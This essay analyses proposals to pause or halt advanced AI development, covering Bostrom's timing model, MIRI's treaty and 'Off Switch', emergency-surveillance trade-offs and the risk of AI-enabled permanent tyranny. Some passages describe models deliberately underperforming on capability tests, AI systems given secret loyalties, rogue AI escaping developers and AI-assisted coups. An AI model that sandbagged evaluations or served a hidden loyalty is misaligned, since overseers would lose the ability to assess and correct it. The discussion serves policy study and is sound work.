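After 9.4 years, another year of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and a launch would have saved roughly four-fifths of them, so the harm from waiting would about equal the benefit. A 50-year halt would make the launch almost perfectly safe, but most people alive today would be dead by then.

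Bostrom also considers versions in which people care less about the distant future, are wary of risk or expect much better lives afterward. In most of them, the best wait is still no more than a few years. A healthy 20-year-old has more reason to wait than a sick 80-year-old, who is less likely to survive the delay.

He argues that the best time for a pause is probably after developers have AGI but before they fully deploy it, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, researchers could test the real system and use it to help with safety work. He expects progress to be very fast for weeks or months and slower after that.

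### How pauses can backfire

Real pauses may also go wrong in ways the model leaves out. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. The apparatus that enforced the pause could also outlast its purpose and make the world more totalitarian.

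The treaty would reduce some of these risks. It applies to governments as well as companies, so it would not simply shift development to the military, and its restrictions on research would keep better algorithms from accumulating. But it would make a temporary halt more likely to become permanent, which is another of Bostrom's concerns. Since the Council must agree to any fundamental change, either the United States or China could prevent the other from lifting the halt. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but the Council could use that year to make sure the country was no longer able to build superintelligence.

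A leading developer could also use part of its lead for extra safety work. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because the pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months, and in late 2026 the top two American companies were nearly tied. For a close race between the United States and China, he suggests that both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and perhaps let inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle.

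### Would a late pause be safe?

Scher and colleagues reject waiting until AGI exists to halt development. Developers cannot reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so they might plan to stop just before that point but stop just after it. Meanwhile, chips would spread to more places, and governments might hide some of them. Scher and colleagues also doubt that early AGI could solve alignment for its developers, because a system that is not yet aligned may not help honestly, and one weak enough to be safe may not be clever enough to solve the problem.

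Bostrom's approach therefore requires the world to be able to stop very quickly at the right moment. If competitors could not stop that quickly, going fast toward AGI would use up the time they needed to arrange a pause. But Scher and colleagues would stop at a point where researchers can study only weaker systems, and what they learn may not apply to a superintelligence. It is hard to say which mistake is more likely, since nobody knows how much safety work depends on having the real system.

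The disagreement is also about values. Even if the risk is 99 percent today and falls by only 1 percent a year, the best policy under Bostrom's formula is to wait about 35 years and then launch superintelligence with a 69 percent risk of killing everyone. From a purely person-affecting view, a small chance of 1,400 more years of life is worth a large chance of losing the few decades people have left.

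Most people would find this appalling, probably because they care whether humanity survives after them. One can add this concern to the model by giving humanity's survival a value in years of life for each person alive today. In the example with a 50 percent risk, a value of 1,400 years raises the best wait from 9.4 years to 17, and a value of 14,000 years raises it to 39. Bostrom leaves such considerations for later work and does not claim that his model alone settles any policy. He also notes that his 2003 paper showed very long delays could be best if one counts future generations. His model is a good reason not to treat delay as harmless, but it is a weak argument against a long halt for anyone who puts much value on the future of humanity.

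### The politics in December 2026

Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not yet willing to sign their treaty. MIRI suggests working up to it in steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. The bill has not become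 law, and in early December Sanders again called for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

A ban in one country would also have a limited effect. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

President Trump has made conflicting statements about AI. In September he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

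The Chinese government is moving toward more AI regulation at home. On November 3 its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay from the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This is encouraging for supporters of a treaty, though the essay is not an offer to negotiate one.

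Britain has proposed something milder. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These measures are closer to the early steps MIRI suggests than to a halt. They could help governments get used to sharing information, but they fall far short of having American and Chinese inspectors work in each other's largest data centers.

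## Preparing the option and deciding when to use it

Governments that are not ready to halt AI development could still build the means to halt it and decide later whether to use them. They could prepare emergency surveillance, or an international authority that takes over in a crisis, in the same way.

### The timing argument

In his 2019 paper, Bostrom considers the view that the world can wait until a specific danger comes into view and then act. One can set out his case against waiting in three premises:

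1. Reliable surveillance and effective global governance take years to build.
2. A danger may become clear only days before the measures have to be working, or may never become clear enough in time.
3. Nothing milder would hold off the danger while governments built them.

If all three are true of some danger, the capacity to stop it has to exist before anyone knows that the danger is real.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Supporters of an international agreement have to explain why the world needs it, answer objections, negotiate the terms and set up institutions to carry them out. Bostrom adds that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Even his example of a success, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, came in 1987, 13 years after chemists first warned of the problem. A dominant power could impose measures faster, but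 he notes that a world with such a power already has a weak form of global governance.

For the second premise, Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory published an article last week, and that a blogger is now posting an explanation of how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments would have hours or days to respond. The example shows that governments could have very little warning, but not how likely that is.

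Superintelligence might give more warning than that. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recalls that following the early Covid figures closely put him only about two weeks ahead of everyone else. He expects something similar with AI. If systems improve gradually, leaders will not need to trust forecasts, because they will see the danger in the systems they already have. But Ord warns that if AI greatly speeds up its own development, the world could skip the intermediate systems that would have provided the warning. People can also recognize a danger too late to prepare for it, as happened with Covid, when it was too late to stockpile masks by the time the need for them was obvious.

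### Turnkey totalitarianism

The main objection to building emergency powers early is that somebody may seize them. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, who wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in 2013. Sanchez imagined a law that put cameras in every home but let the police switch them on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law scrupulously for years, but the cameras would be hard to get rid of, and a later official could use them out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", and the risk exists even if the people who build the system never intend to use it.

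A standby system could also do harm even if no one seizes it. Bostrom notes that design flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation, and that other governments might copy the system without its safeguards.

He replies that refusing to build the system may not be safer. If a few cities had already been destroyed, frightened governments might start a crash program of universal surveillance or lock up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting an attack. A careful project begun in calmer times might prevent this, and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism.

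This is plausible, but it assumes that a frightened government would be content with the careful system. The government might instead take over the cameras and remove the safeguards, which would be quicker than building a system from nothing. The early project also creates some danger even if no crisis comes, which the crash program does not.

### When preparation pays

A simple model shows how these considerations fit together. Preparing is worthwhile if

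*p* × *e* × *L* > *k* + *a* × *T*.

Here *p* is the chance that the condition for stabilization is met, *e* is the amount by which preparation raises the chance of averting the catastrophe if it is met, and *L* is the loss from the catastrophe. On the other side, *k* is the cost of keeping the system on standby, *a* is the amount by which preparation raises the chance of abuse, and *T* is the loss from that abuse.

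Suppose *p* is 5 percent, *e* is 0.5 and *L* is 100. The expected benefit of preparing is then 2.5. If *k* is 0.2 and *T* is 80, the answer depends on *a* as follows.

| Added chance of abuse | Expected cost | Expected benefit | Worth preparing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 2% | 1.8 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 3% | 2.6 | 2.5 | No |

All these numbers are illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to small changes in them. Preparation stops being worthwhile when *a* passes about 2.9 percent, and nobody can estimate the chance of abuse to within a percentage point. The next section covers how likely abuse is and how long it would last.

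Bostrom's reply to the turnkey objection is a claim about *a*. Suppose a careful system has a 4 percent chance of ending in abuse. Without it, there is a 10 percent chance of a crash program, and 30 percent of crash programs end in abuse, so the chance of abuse through a crash program is 3 percent. If the careful system prevents every crash program, *a* is only 1 percent. If it prevents half of them, *a* is 2.5 percent, and preparing is barely worthwhile. If it prevents none, *a* is 4 percent, and preparing is a mistake. With these numbers, the careful system has to prevent at least three-eighths of crash programs for preparing to be worthwhile.

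The model's most serious omission is false alarms. A government with an emergency system may, in good faith, switch it on when there is no emergency. Suppose preparation creates a 10 percent chance of an unnecessary activation, which does 5 units of harm. This adds 0.5 to the expected cost. When *a* is 2 percent, the expected cost is then 2.3 and preparing is still worthwhile. If the chance of an unnecessary activation is 20 percent, the expected cost rises to 2.8 and preparing is no longer worthwhile.

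The model also treats *p* as fixed, but preparing could change it. A credible ability to halt everyone's AI projects might lower *p* by making racing less attractive. It might also raise *p* by making governments complacent about the milder measures that would keep the condition from arising. The model also compares preparing now only with never preparing, although a government could wait for more information, at the risk of starting too late.

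Finally, "preparing" covers many different measures. A register of AI chips is cheap and would be of little use against dissidents, while a camera in every home would be very useful against them. One should therefore apply the inequality to each measure separately, and some may pass while others fail.

### The Off Switch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) contains the most developed proposal of this kind. It calls for the world to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI development and deployment everywhere, for decades if necessary. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI, and Scher later helped write its draft treaty.

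Barnett and Scher think the world should eventually use the switch, and MIRI restated that view in April 2026. But their main request is to "preserve the option to Halt", which they think should appeal even to people who see no need for a halt now. Malo Bourgon of MIRI likewise told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off switch does not mean shutting down all AI development, according to openparliament.ca.

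The switch would let authorities choose how long to halt AI activities and whether to stop only the training of new models or also the use of existing ones. Stopping terrorists from misusing a model might require different steps than stopping a model that has escaped its developers. Barnett and Scher divide a full halt into three stages: dealing with the immediate danger, a pause of months to years, and a moratorium that lasts as long as necessary. A minimal version might cover only the United States. If American companies had a large lead, the government could halt them first and use the lead to negotiate with other countries, but if the lead were small, China would have to stop at the same time.

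*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that terms like "kill switch" are misleading because stopping AI is a matter of laws and institutions as well as engineering. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a shutdown works only if people notice the danger in time, can find the systems responsible, and can interrupt them without creating a greater hazard. The last condition could fail if hospitals or power grids depended on the same systems. Switching off an AI also will not undo the consequences if people have already acted on what it produced.

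Some preparations therefore involve systems outside the AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends ways to identify the hardware a rogue AI is running on, and circuit breakers to keep failures from spreading through stock markets, power grids and supply chains. If the AI has reached only a few data centers, shutting them down is fairly simple.

Companies already sell small versions of the switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can stop a single AI agent or everything on a company's account by blocking the credentials that agents need. The article also mentions that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips in 2024 that would not run without a valid license.

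A worldwide licensing system would be a powerful off switch, but it would also illustrate the turnkey problem, because whoever issued the licenses could refuse them to a commercial rival, an opposition party or a whole country. Barnett and Scher recognize this danger and also consider that a misaligned AI might use the switch to shut down other AIs. They think a treaty with the same obligations for everyone would be harder to hijack than control by one country. Still, in their comparison of strategies, they rate the Off Switch's risk of a bad lock-in as medium, and its risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low.

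They also write that the ability to halt AI "should be uncontroversial", which is too strong if that ability can be abused. But the Off Switch would mostly monitor chips and data centers rather than people's homes, so it would probably add much less risk of abuse than the High-tech Panopticon.

Putting off the decision to build it is also risky, because the option can disappear. Once dangerous models are on thousands of private computers, no authority can recall them, and as training becomes more efficient, inspectors have to track more and more chips. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments could judge a model partly by whether an Off Switch would still be feasible if anyone could download the model.

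### How much evidence is enough?

Barnett and Scher warn that the tests for when to use the option have to be forward-looking, because "if the Off Switch is pressed too late, humanity loses". If a halt took a year to put into effect, and clear evidence of danger appeared only six months before the catastrophe, governments would have to start the halt six months before they had that evidence. Yet *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that governments may not become concerned enough to consider a halt until there is an emergency.

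Acting too early also has drawbacks. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Ord signed it, but Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, did not, and thinks in hindsight that the pause would have achieved almost nothing. The models of the time were too weak to be a direct threat or to help much with safety research. Like Bostrom, Wiblin worries that a premature halt would make people less willing to stop again later. Ord replies that a long halt might become normal, as investors write off their losses and new ones stop betting on unrestricted progress. Neither has much evidence for his prediction.

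One can state the trade-off more exactly. Let *q* be the probability that the condition holds, *G* the loss that acting would avert if it does, and *H* the harm that acting would do if it does not. Acting is better than waiting if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*H*, or

*q* > *H* / (*G* + *H*).

Suppose *G* is 50, the value of *e* × *L* in the earlier example. If a halt of a few weeks would cause 0.5 units of harm, it is justified once the condition is about 1 percent likely to hold. A halt that causes 5 units of harm is justified at 9 percent, and one that causes 50 units at 50 percent. A brief halt will usually avert less by itself, so its true threshold is higher. But it can give investigators time to find out whether a longer one is necessary, which is a good reason to respond in stages.

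The threshold applies to one decision, but monitors would check for danger repeatedly, and each check could be wrong. A test with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each month has a 70 percent chance of at least one in ten years. Requiring two independent tests to agree would cut this to about 1 percent. But if each test detects 90 percent of real dangers, the two together detect only 81 percent, so the chance of missing a real danger nearly doubles. Which error matters more again depends on *G* and *H*.

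### What the evidence has to show

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends setting "tripwire capabilities" in advance, such as abilities that could pose extreme risks. If tests show that a model has one, the developer must stop until it has effective safeguards. Agreeing on the list beforehand makes it harder for people with money or prestige at stake to decide, once a model has one of these capabilities, that it should not have been on the list.

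A tripwire can show that a system is dangerous, but the condition for stabilization also requires that coordination is failing, milder measures are inadequate, and drastic ones might still work. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026, for example, were evidence of a dangerous capability, but ordinary security could have stopped nearly all of them.

Evidence of failed coordination might include a developer that refuses to stop after crossing an agreed line, inspectors who find hidden data centers, or talks that miss a deadline. A sensible trigger for drastic measures would combine a test of capability with some sign that ordinary restraint has failed. For an easily made weapon, that sign might come too late, so governments would have to judge in advance which discoveries ordinary policing could not contain.

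Capability tests can also understate what a model can do. Barnett and Scher note that developers may deliberately make a model do badly on a test, that a model may do badly on purpose, and that researchers do not know how to establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous.

Some evidence would emerge without a test. Barnett and Scher list possible "warning shots", such as a small disaster, an AI that slowly gathers resources on its own, or one that tries to do something harmful and fails. But they observe that the same evidence can convince some people and not others, so they propose finding out in advance what would persuade the officials who have to decide.

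### Who judges?

Engineers may be best placed to notice a danger, but usually only senior officials have the authority to stop a project for months. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* therefore proposes that any member of staff be able to trigger an initial halt through one designated contact, with longer halts requiring more senior approval.

Letting any employee call a halt makes missed alarms less likely but false alarms more likely. In a large project, somebody will probably call a halt by mistake, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Such a mistake is tolerable if the first halt lasts only a day, but it would be absurd to let one employee start worldwide surveillance.

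Extending a halt from one company to the world also means that parties with conflicting interests must judge whether it is needed. Governments may want to dismiss an alarm if their companies are ahead and raise one if their companies are behind. Ord suggests that five judges could settle by majority vote any dispute over whether a project has broken a moratorium, as courts settle cases that no written rule anticipated. A similar panel could decide whether the trigger for drastic measures has been met, provided the panel already exists and its members have seen the technical evidence.

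A panel could still be too slow if a warning gives only hours to act. A short halt might then begin automatically and end unless the panel confirms it. Speed would matter less for longer measures, so the authorities could require stronger evidence before imposing them.

### How the measures end

Automatic expiry is the simplest protection against an emergency that never ends. The authority loses its powers on a fixed date unless somebody makes a case for renewing them. Scientists have proposed fixed terms for restrictions on other technologies. For example, Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* reports that several scientific organizations called for a 10-year moratorium on editing genes that children would inherit.

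One weakness of a fixed end date is that nobody knows in advance when the danger will be over. Medical Xpress (2019) published an argument against an earlier moratorium on gene editing on the grounds that arbitrary timelines adapt badly to rapid changes in science and public opinion. A fixed date also lets developers prepare to race on the day the halt ends.

The other weakness is that an expiry date does not guarantee that a measure will end. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the legal basis for the NSA's phone-records program, had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it several times. In March 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, the German government ordered the country's oldest nuclear reactors offline for three months, and none of them restarted.

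Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence with no automatic end. He dislikes the word "pause" because it suggests that everybody wants superintelligence, only a little later. He compares a moratorium to deciding not to go skydiving. Someone who has decided this can change their mind if they see good evidence that it is safe, but they do not have to go just because six months have passed. Development would resume only after a decision to resume it, which Ord thinks should have the support of at least half the people on Earth.

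He would not draw up a complete list of conditions in advance, because people may not yet know what they should be. Others have proposed somewhat more definite tests. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, describes a call in late 2025 for a ban until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. Barnett and Scher would require "justified confidence" that development will not cause a catastrophe, and MIRI's later treaty suggests similar conditions. All of these still require somebody to judge whether enough scientists agree or whether confidence is justified, so they do not remove the problem of who decides.

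The choice between the two exit rules matters most when people disagree. Under MIRI's treaty, either the United States or China could prolong the halt by refusing to lift it. If the halt expired automatically, either could end it by refusing to renew it. The same problem arose in the gene-editing debate, where supporters of the moratorium wanted broad consensus before anyone went ahead, and the article on Medical Xpress asked why the moratorium itself should not need it too. If both going ahead and stopping require consensus and there is none, the outcome is whichever one is the default.

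Wiblin also warns that by the time a ban is lifted, many developers may have caught up with the leader and be waiting just below the limit. The race that followed could be more crowded than the one the ban interrupted. In response, Ord suggests restricting the supply of chips as well, perhaps by having ASML stop making its most advanced machines. This would make lifting the ban safer but the ban itself more drastic.

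The better default probably depends on which mistake is harder to correct. Ord's rule suits a ban on superintelligence, because ending the ban too soon may be irreversible. Automatic expiry suits emergency surveillance better, because if the surveillance goes on too long, the people who could end it may lose the freedom to organize against it. One agreement could contain both rules. The limit on AI training would stay until governments lifted it, while the power to search homes or monitor researchers would lapse every year unless they renewed it. But enforcing the limit might come to depend on that power, especially once training needs only a few chips, and governments would then have a strong reason to keep renewing it.

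## The risk of permanent tyranny

How much emergency power is worth building depends partly on how likely somebody is to abuse it and how long the abuse would last. Many countries have recovered from years of oppression, but they might not recover from lock-in, in which a regime or set of values becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

The economist Bryan Caplan examines the risk of permanent tyranny in "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Authoritarian governments mostly want obedience, while totalitarian ones try to remake their citizens and control nearly every part of their lives. Caplan writes that such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. But the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long, and he asks whether that was inevitable or lucky.

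### How past dictatorships ended

Military defeat ended Nazi Germany after 12 years. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and Caplan thinks he would have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their systems softened only under their successors. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave laborers. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farming become private in all but name. Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

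A tyranny can survive its people's misery. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. Reform came when conditions were comparatively good, because the new leaders were no longer willing to accept the consequences of the old policies. Many officials had seen richer and freer countries and lost faith in their own.

A regime can protect its officials from such doubts by closing its borders. But then it stops learning from other countries and may fall so far behind that a neighbor can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, since it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

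Revolts have usually needed help from inside the regime to succeed. In Romania in 1989, the crowds won after the army changed sides. Advanced AI could let rulers govern without the soldiers and officials who might otherwise side with a revolt.

| What ended or softened the regime | Example | How a world authority with advanced AI could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by rivals | Nazi Germany, 1945 | It would have no rivals |
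| Succession | China after Mao's death in 1976 | AI officials do not age, and better medicine might keep a ruler alive |
| Loss of faith among the elite | The Soviet Union under Gorbachev | AI could replace doubtful officials, and there would be no freer country to envy |
| Revolt | Romania, 1989 | Automated soldiers would not change sides |

Blocking only one of these routes might not achieve much. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

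The Soviet Union lasted 74 years. If a regime has a 1 in 74 chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in a million. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to reduce the yearly risk about twentyfold, to 0.07 percent.

### How lock-in could work

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make a far greater reduction possible. They claim only that lock-in would be feasible and say little about whether anyone would choose it. Their argument has three steps.

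The first step is to preserve a detailed specification of what the regime wants. Written laws are a poor way to do this because situations arise that their writers never considered. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. But a regime could store an AI that had spent years learning its founders' views, or perhaps a digital copy of a founder's brain, and ask it about each new case.

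A regime can also keep digital data from decaying by storing several copies and regularly restoring the version that most of them share. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption between checks, the chance of restoring the wrong version is about 0.03 percent with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five. If the regime keeps copies all over the world, no local disaster can destroy them all.

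The second step is to build institutions that keep pursuing these goals. Human officials want other things too, such as status and safety, and their views change. A regime could instead use AI systems for every essential job and test them in thousands of simulated crises. It could regularly reset them to an earlier state, have them supervise one another, and refer hard decisions to fresh copies of the original AI.

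The third step is to defend the institutions. Finnveden and colleagues assume the regime already has unchallenged military and economic power. It would then have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a comparable rival power, or escaping to settle other parts of space. If necessary, it could assign a human-level AI to watch each person.

Watching everyone this way would have been unaffordable when they made their estimate. They put the price of renting roughly enough computing power to match a human brain at $10 an hour in 2022, or $87,600 a year. At that price, watching all 8.3 billion people would cost nearly six times today's world GDP. The price would have to fall almost 600-fold for the cost to reach 1 percent of GDP. That would take 11 years at the fastest historical rate they cite, 300-fold a decade, and 36 years at the slowest, sixfold a decade. They also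 expect that much less surveillance would be enough.

Conditional stabilization could provide much of what the third step requires. Finnveden and colleagues note that any civilization facing weapons that could destroy it would have to control them, so a regime seeking lock-in might need little extra surveillance. If states created a singleton by treaty, it would also start with the dominance that an ordinary dictator would have to win.

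### The weakest step

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments for storing goals and defending institutions solid, but are less certain about the step that depends on solving the alignment problem. They argue that a dominant regime would face an easier version of that problem, because it would need only human-level AI and could take as long as it liked to check each system. If the regime failed to align its AI, the likely result would be rule by misaligned AI.

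Even an aligned AI might drift as it learned about the world. Voting among copies would deal with random drift. If 101 copies each had an independent 10 percent chance of drifting, the chance of a majority drifting would be negligible. But a vote would not help if the same new argument persuaded all of them. A cautious regime could ban the argument, or stop philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years because it could stagnate in this way.

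The human rulers pose a further difficulty. If they keep the power to change the AI's goals, their successors may use it to reform the regime. If they give up that power, they can no longer correct a mistake or change their own minds. Finnveden and colleagues accept that very few people might be willing to give it up. But a regime could commit gradually, making itself stable for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and becoming more rigid as its leaders grew more certain of their views.

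The second step therefore seems uncertain but plausible. Even partial success would be alarming, since a tyranny that drifted into something better after 1,000 years would still have ruined the lives of dozens of generations.

### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000.

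| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same technology exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

He worries about genetic screening because a regime could use it to keep independent thinkers out of the ruling party or prevent their birth. The last two figures matter more here. They imply that uniting the world makes lasting tyranny 250 times as likely as keeping today's number of countries.

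Caplan admits that his estimates involve guesswork and offers them mainly to clarify the debate. There are very few cases to learn from, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one. The estimates also fit poorly with his claim that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If a single world state carries a 25 percent risk and the overall risk is 5 percent, the chance of a single world state can be at most 20 percent. If "likely" means at least 50 percent, the overall risk should be at least 12.5 percent, unless he expects most world governments to leave countries formally independent.

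The estimates also predate modern AI. In his work on singletons, Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI might let one nation subjugate the rest. Caplan thinks nobody could keep such a breakthrough to themselves long enough to do so, and that any world government would therefore have to begin democratically. His 25 percent estimate therefore mostly reflects the risk that a democratic world government decays into tyranny.

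This risk should be smaller if the government is temporary. If the 25 percent is spread evenly over 500 years of world government, the yearly risk is about 0.06 percent, and an authority that actually dissolved after 20 years would carry a risk of about 1 percent. In practice, the risk might be highest at the start, when an emergency has just given a few people enormous power.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also says such outcomes are not particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance at home and abroad. But it warns, as Caplan does, that totalitarians could capture institutions created to prevent other catastrophes.

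### Would a global state do the job?

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, challenges the assumption that a global state with the power to prevent catastrophes would use it for that purpose. Such a state could prevent catastrophes only if it stayed in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, blame unpopular groups for its failures and hold back new industries, which could create rivals. In Europe, for example, merchants and industrialists grew rich and then demanded political influence from the old landowners.

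Every ambitious faction would also want to control the state, including those that don't care about global catastrophes. The essay points out that governments can already solve many problems within their borders but often make them worse, for instance by subsidizing fossil fuels. A global state could spread the cost of such favors over even more people, and each voter would have even less influence.

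The essay makes a good argument against assuming that power is enough to prevent catastrophe, though it applies best to catastrophes that a ruling group expects to survive. Officials can profit from a fuel subsidy while others breathe the smoke, but few would profit from a pathogen that could kill them.

The essay also argues that a global state would look for dangerous technologies to keep its subjects weak. Such a state would certainly want powerful AI to watch people and might keep nuclear weapons. But it would have less reason than today's rival states to build ever deadlier weapons, because it would have no equal to fight.

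The essay instead favors faster invention by many independent people, in the hope that protective technologies arrive in time. This would not help against what Nielsen calls dominant recipes for ruin. The essay accepts that modest international policing of nuclear weapons and similar dangers could help, so its objection is to the combination of a world state and universal surveillance.

### Tyranny without stabilization

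The world could also become a tyranny without any emergency measures. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in a democracy. Coups have always needed cooperation from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- A head of state or company could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
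- Somebody inside a developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which might stay hidden until the systems ran an army or a government.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI, and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or hack their opponents' systems.

None of these requires a world government, though a group that took over a leading AI power might later create one. A commenter on the work adds that a human coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with the takeover and could hardly ask other people to check it.

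There is already evidence that AI helps an existing autocracy. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied how Chinese local governments used facial recognition. Their data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest, local police agencies bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras.

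Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the technology worked. The police bought it where they expected trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would have been misleading. Some weather makes protests more likely, and the police have no control over it. They found that such weather led to less unrest where the police had already acquired more AI than where they had acquired less. AI that local governments had bought for other purposes had no such effect, which suggests that the police systems reduced unrest.

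The companies that sold the AI benefited too. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a company produced about 49 percent more software products, including products for ordinary customers, and was three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression funded innovation, which could make repression more effective.

Beraja and colleagues report results about protest, and do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Caplan thinks protest was never the main threat to totalitarian regimes. He expects better surveillance to do little to prolong them, because the real danger comes from secret sceptics in the ruling party. But Beraja and colleagues also found that police agencies that bought more AI later hired fewer police and shifted toward skilled desk jobs. If this continued, a government would depend on fewer people who could refuse an order, which would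 affect how long it could last.

### Which path is more dangerous?

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty to halt AI development would create some risk of authoritarianism, but think the current path creates more. They give no figures, and they support the treaty, so they have reason to be optimistic about it. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because the race is producing the loyal AI workforce that a permanent tyranny would need, and a halt would delay it. Forethought adds that a leading country or company could use a temporary advantage to claim scarce resources or shape regulation in its favor, until nobody could catch up.

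If they are right, the fear of tyranny could be a reason for a halt. Suppose the chance of permanent tyranny is 5 percent if development continues and 3 percent under the treaty. In the earlier model of when preparation is worthwhile, the added chance of abuse would be minus 2 percentage points. This reasoning doesn't support the High-tech Panopticon, which would require powerful AI and give it to the authorities.

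A halt might also just postpone the danger. It might be followed by a single, monitored project, which would be easier to inspect than a dozen competing ones, but anyone who took control of that project would have no rivals.

Nobody can say with much confidence whether permanent tyranny or the catastrophe that stabilization is meant to prevent is more likely. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, which is twice Caplan's figure for tyranny and covers a much shorter period. But the 10 percent figure is a summary of opinions, and Caplan's estimate mostly doesn't account for AI.

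Tyranny could be as deadly as the disasters that stabilization is supposed to prevent. About a quarter of Cambodia's people died in three years of Khmer Rouge rule. A world regime that killed the same share would kill two billion people, well above Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization. A regime that made people docile with drugs or genetic engineering might kill far fewer, though many would still consider it a disaster.

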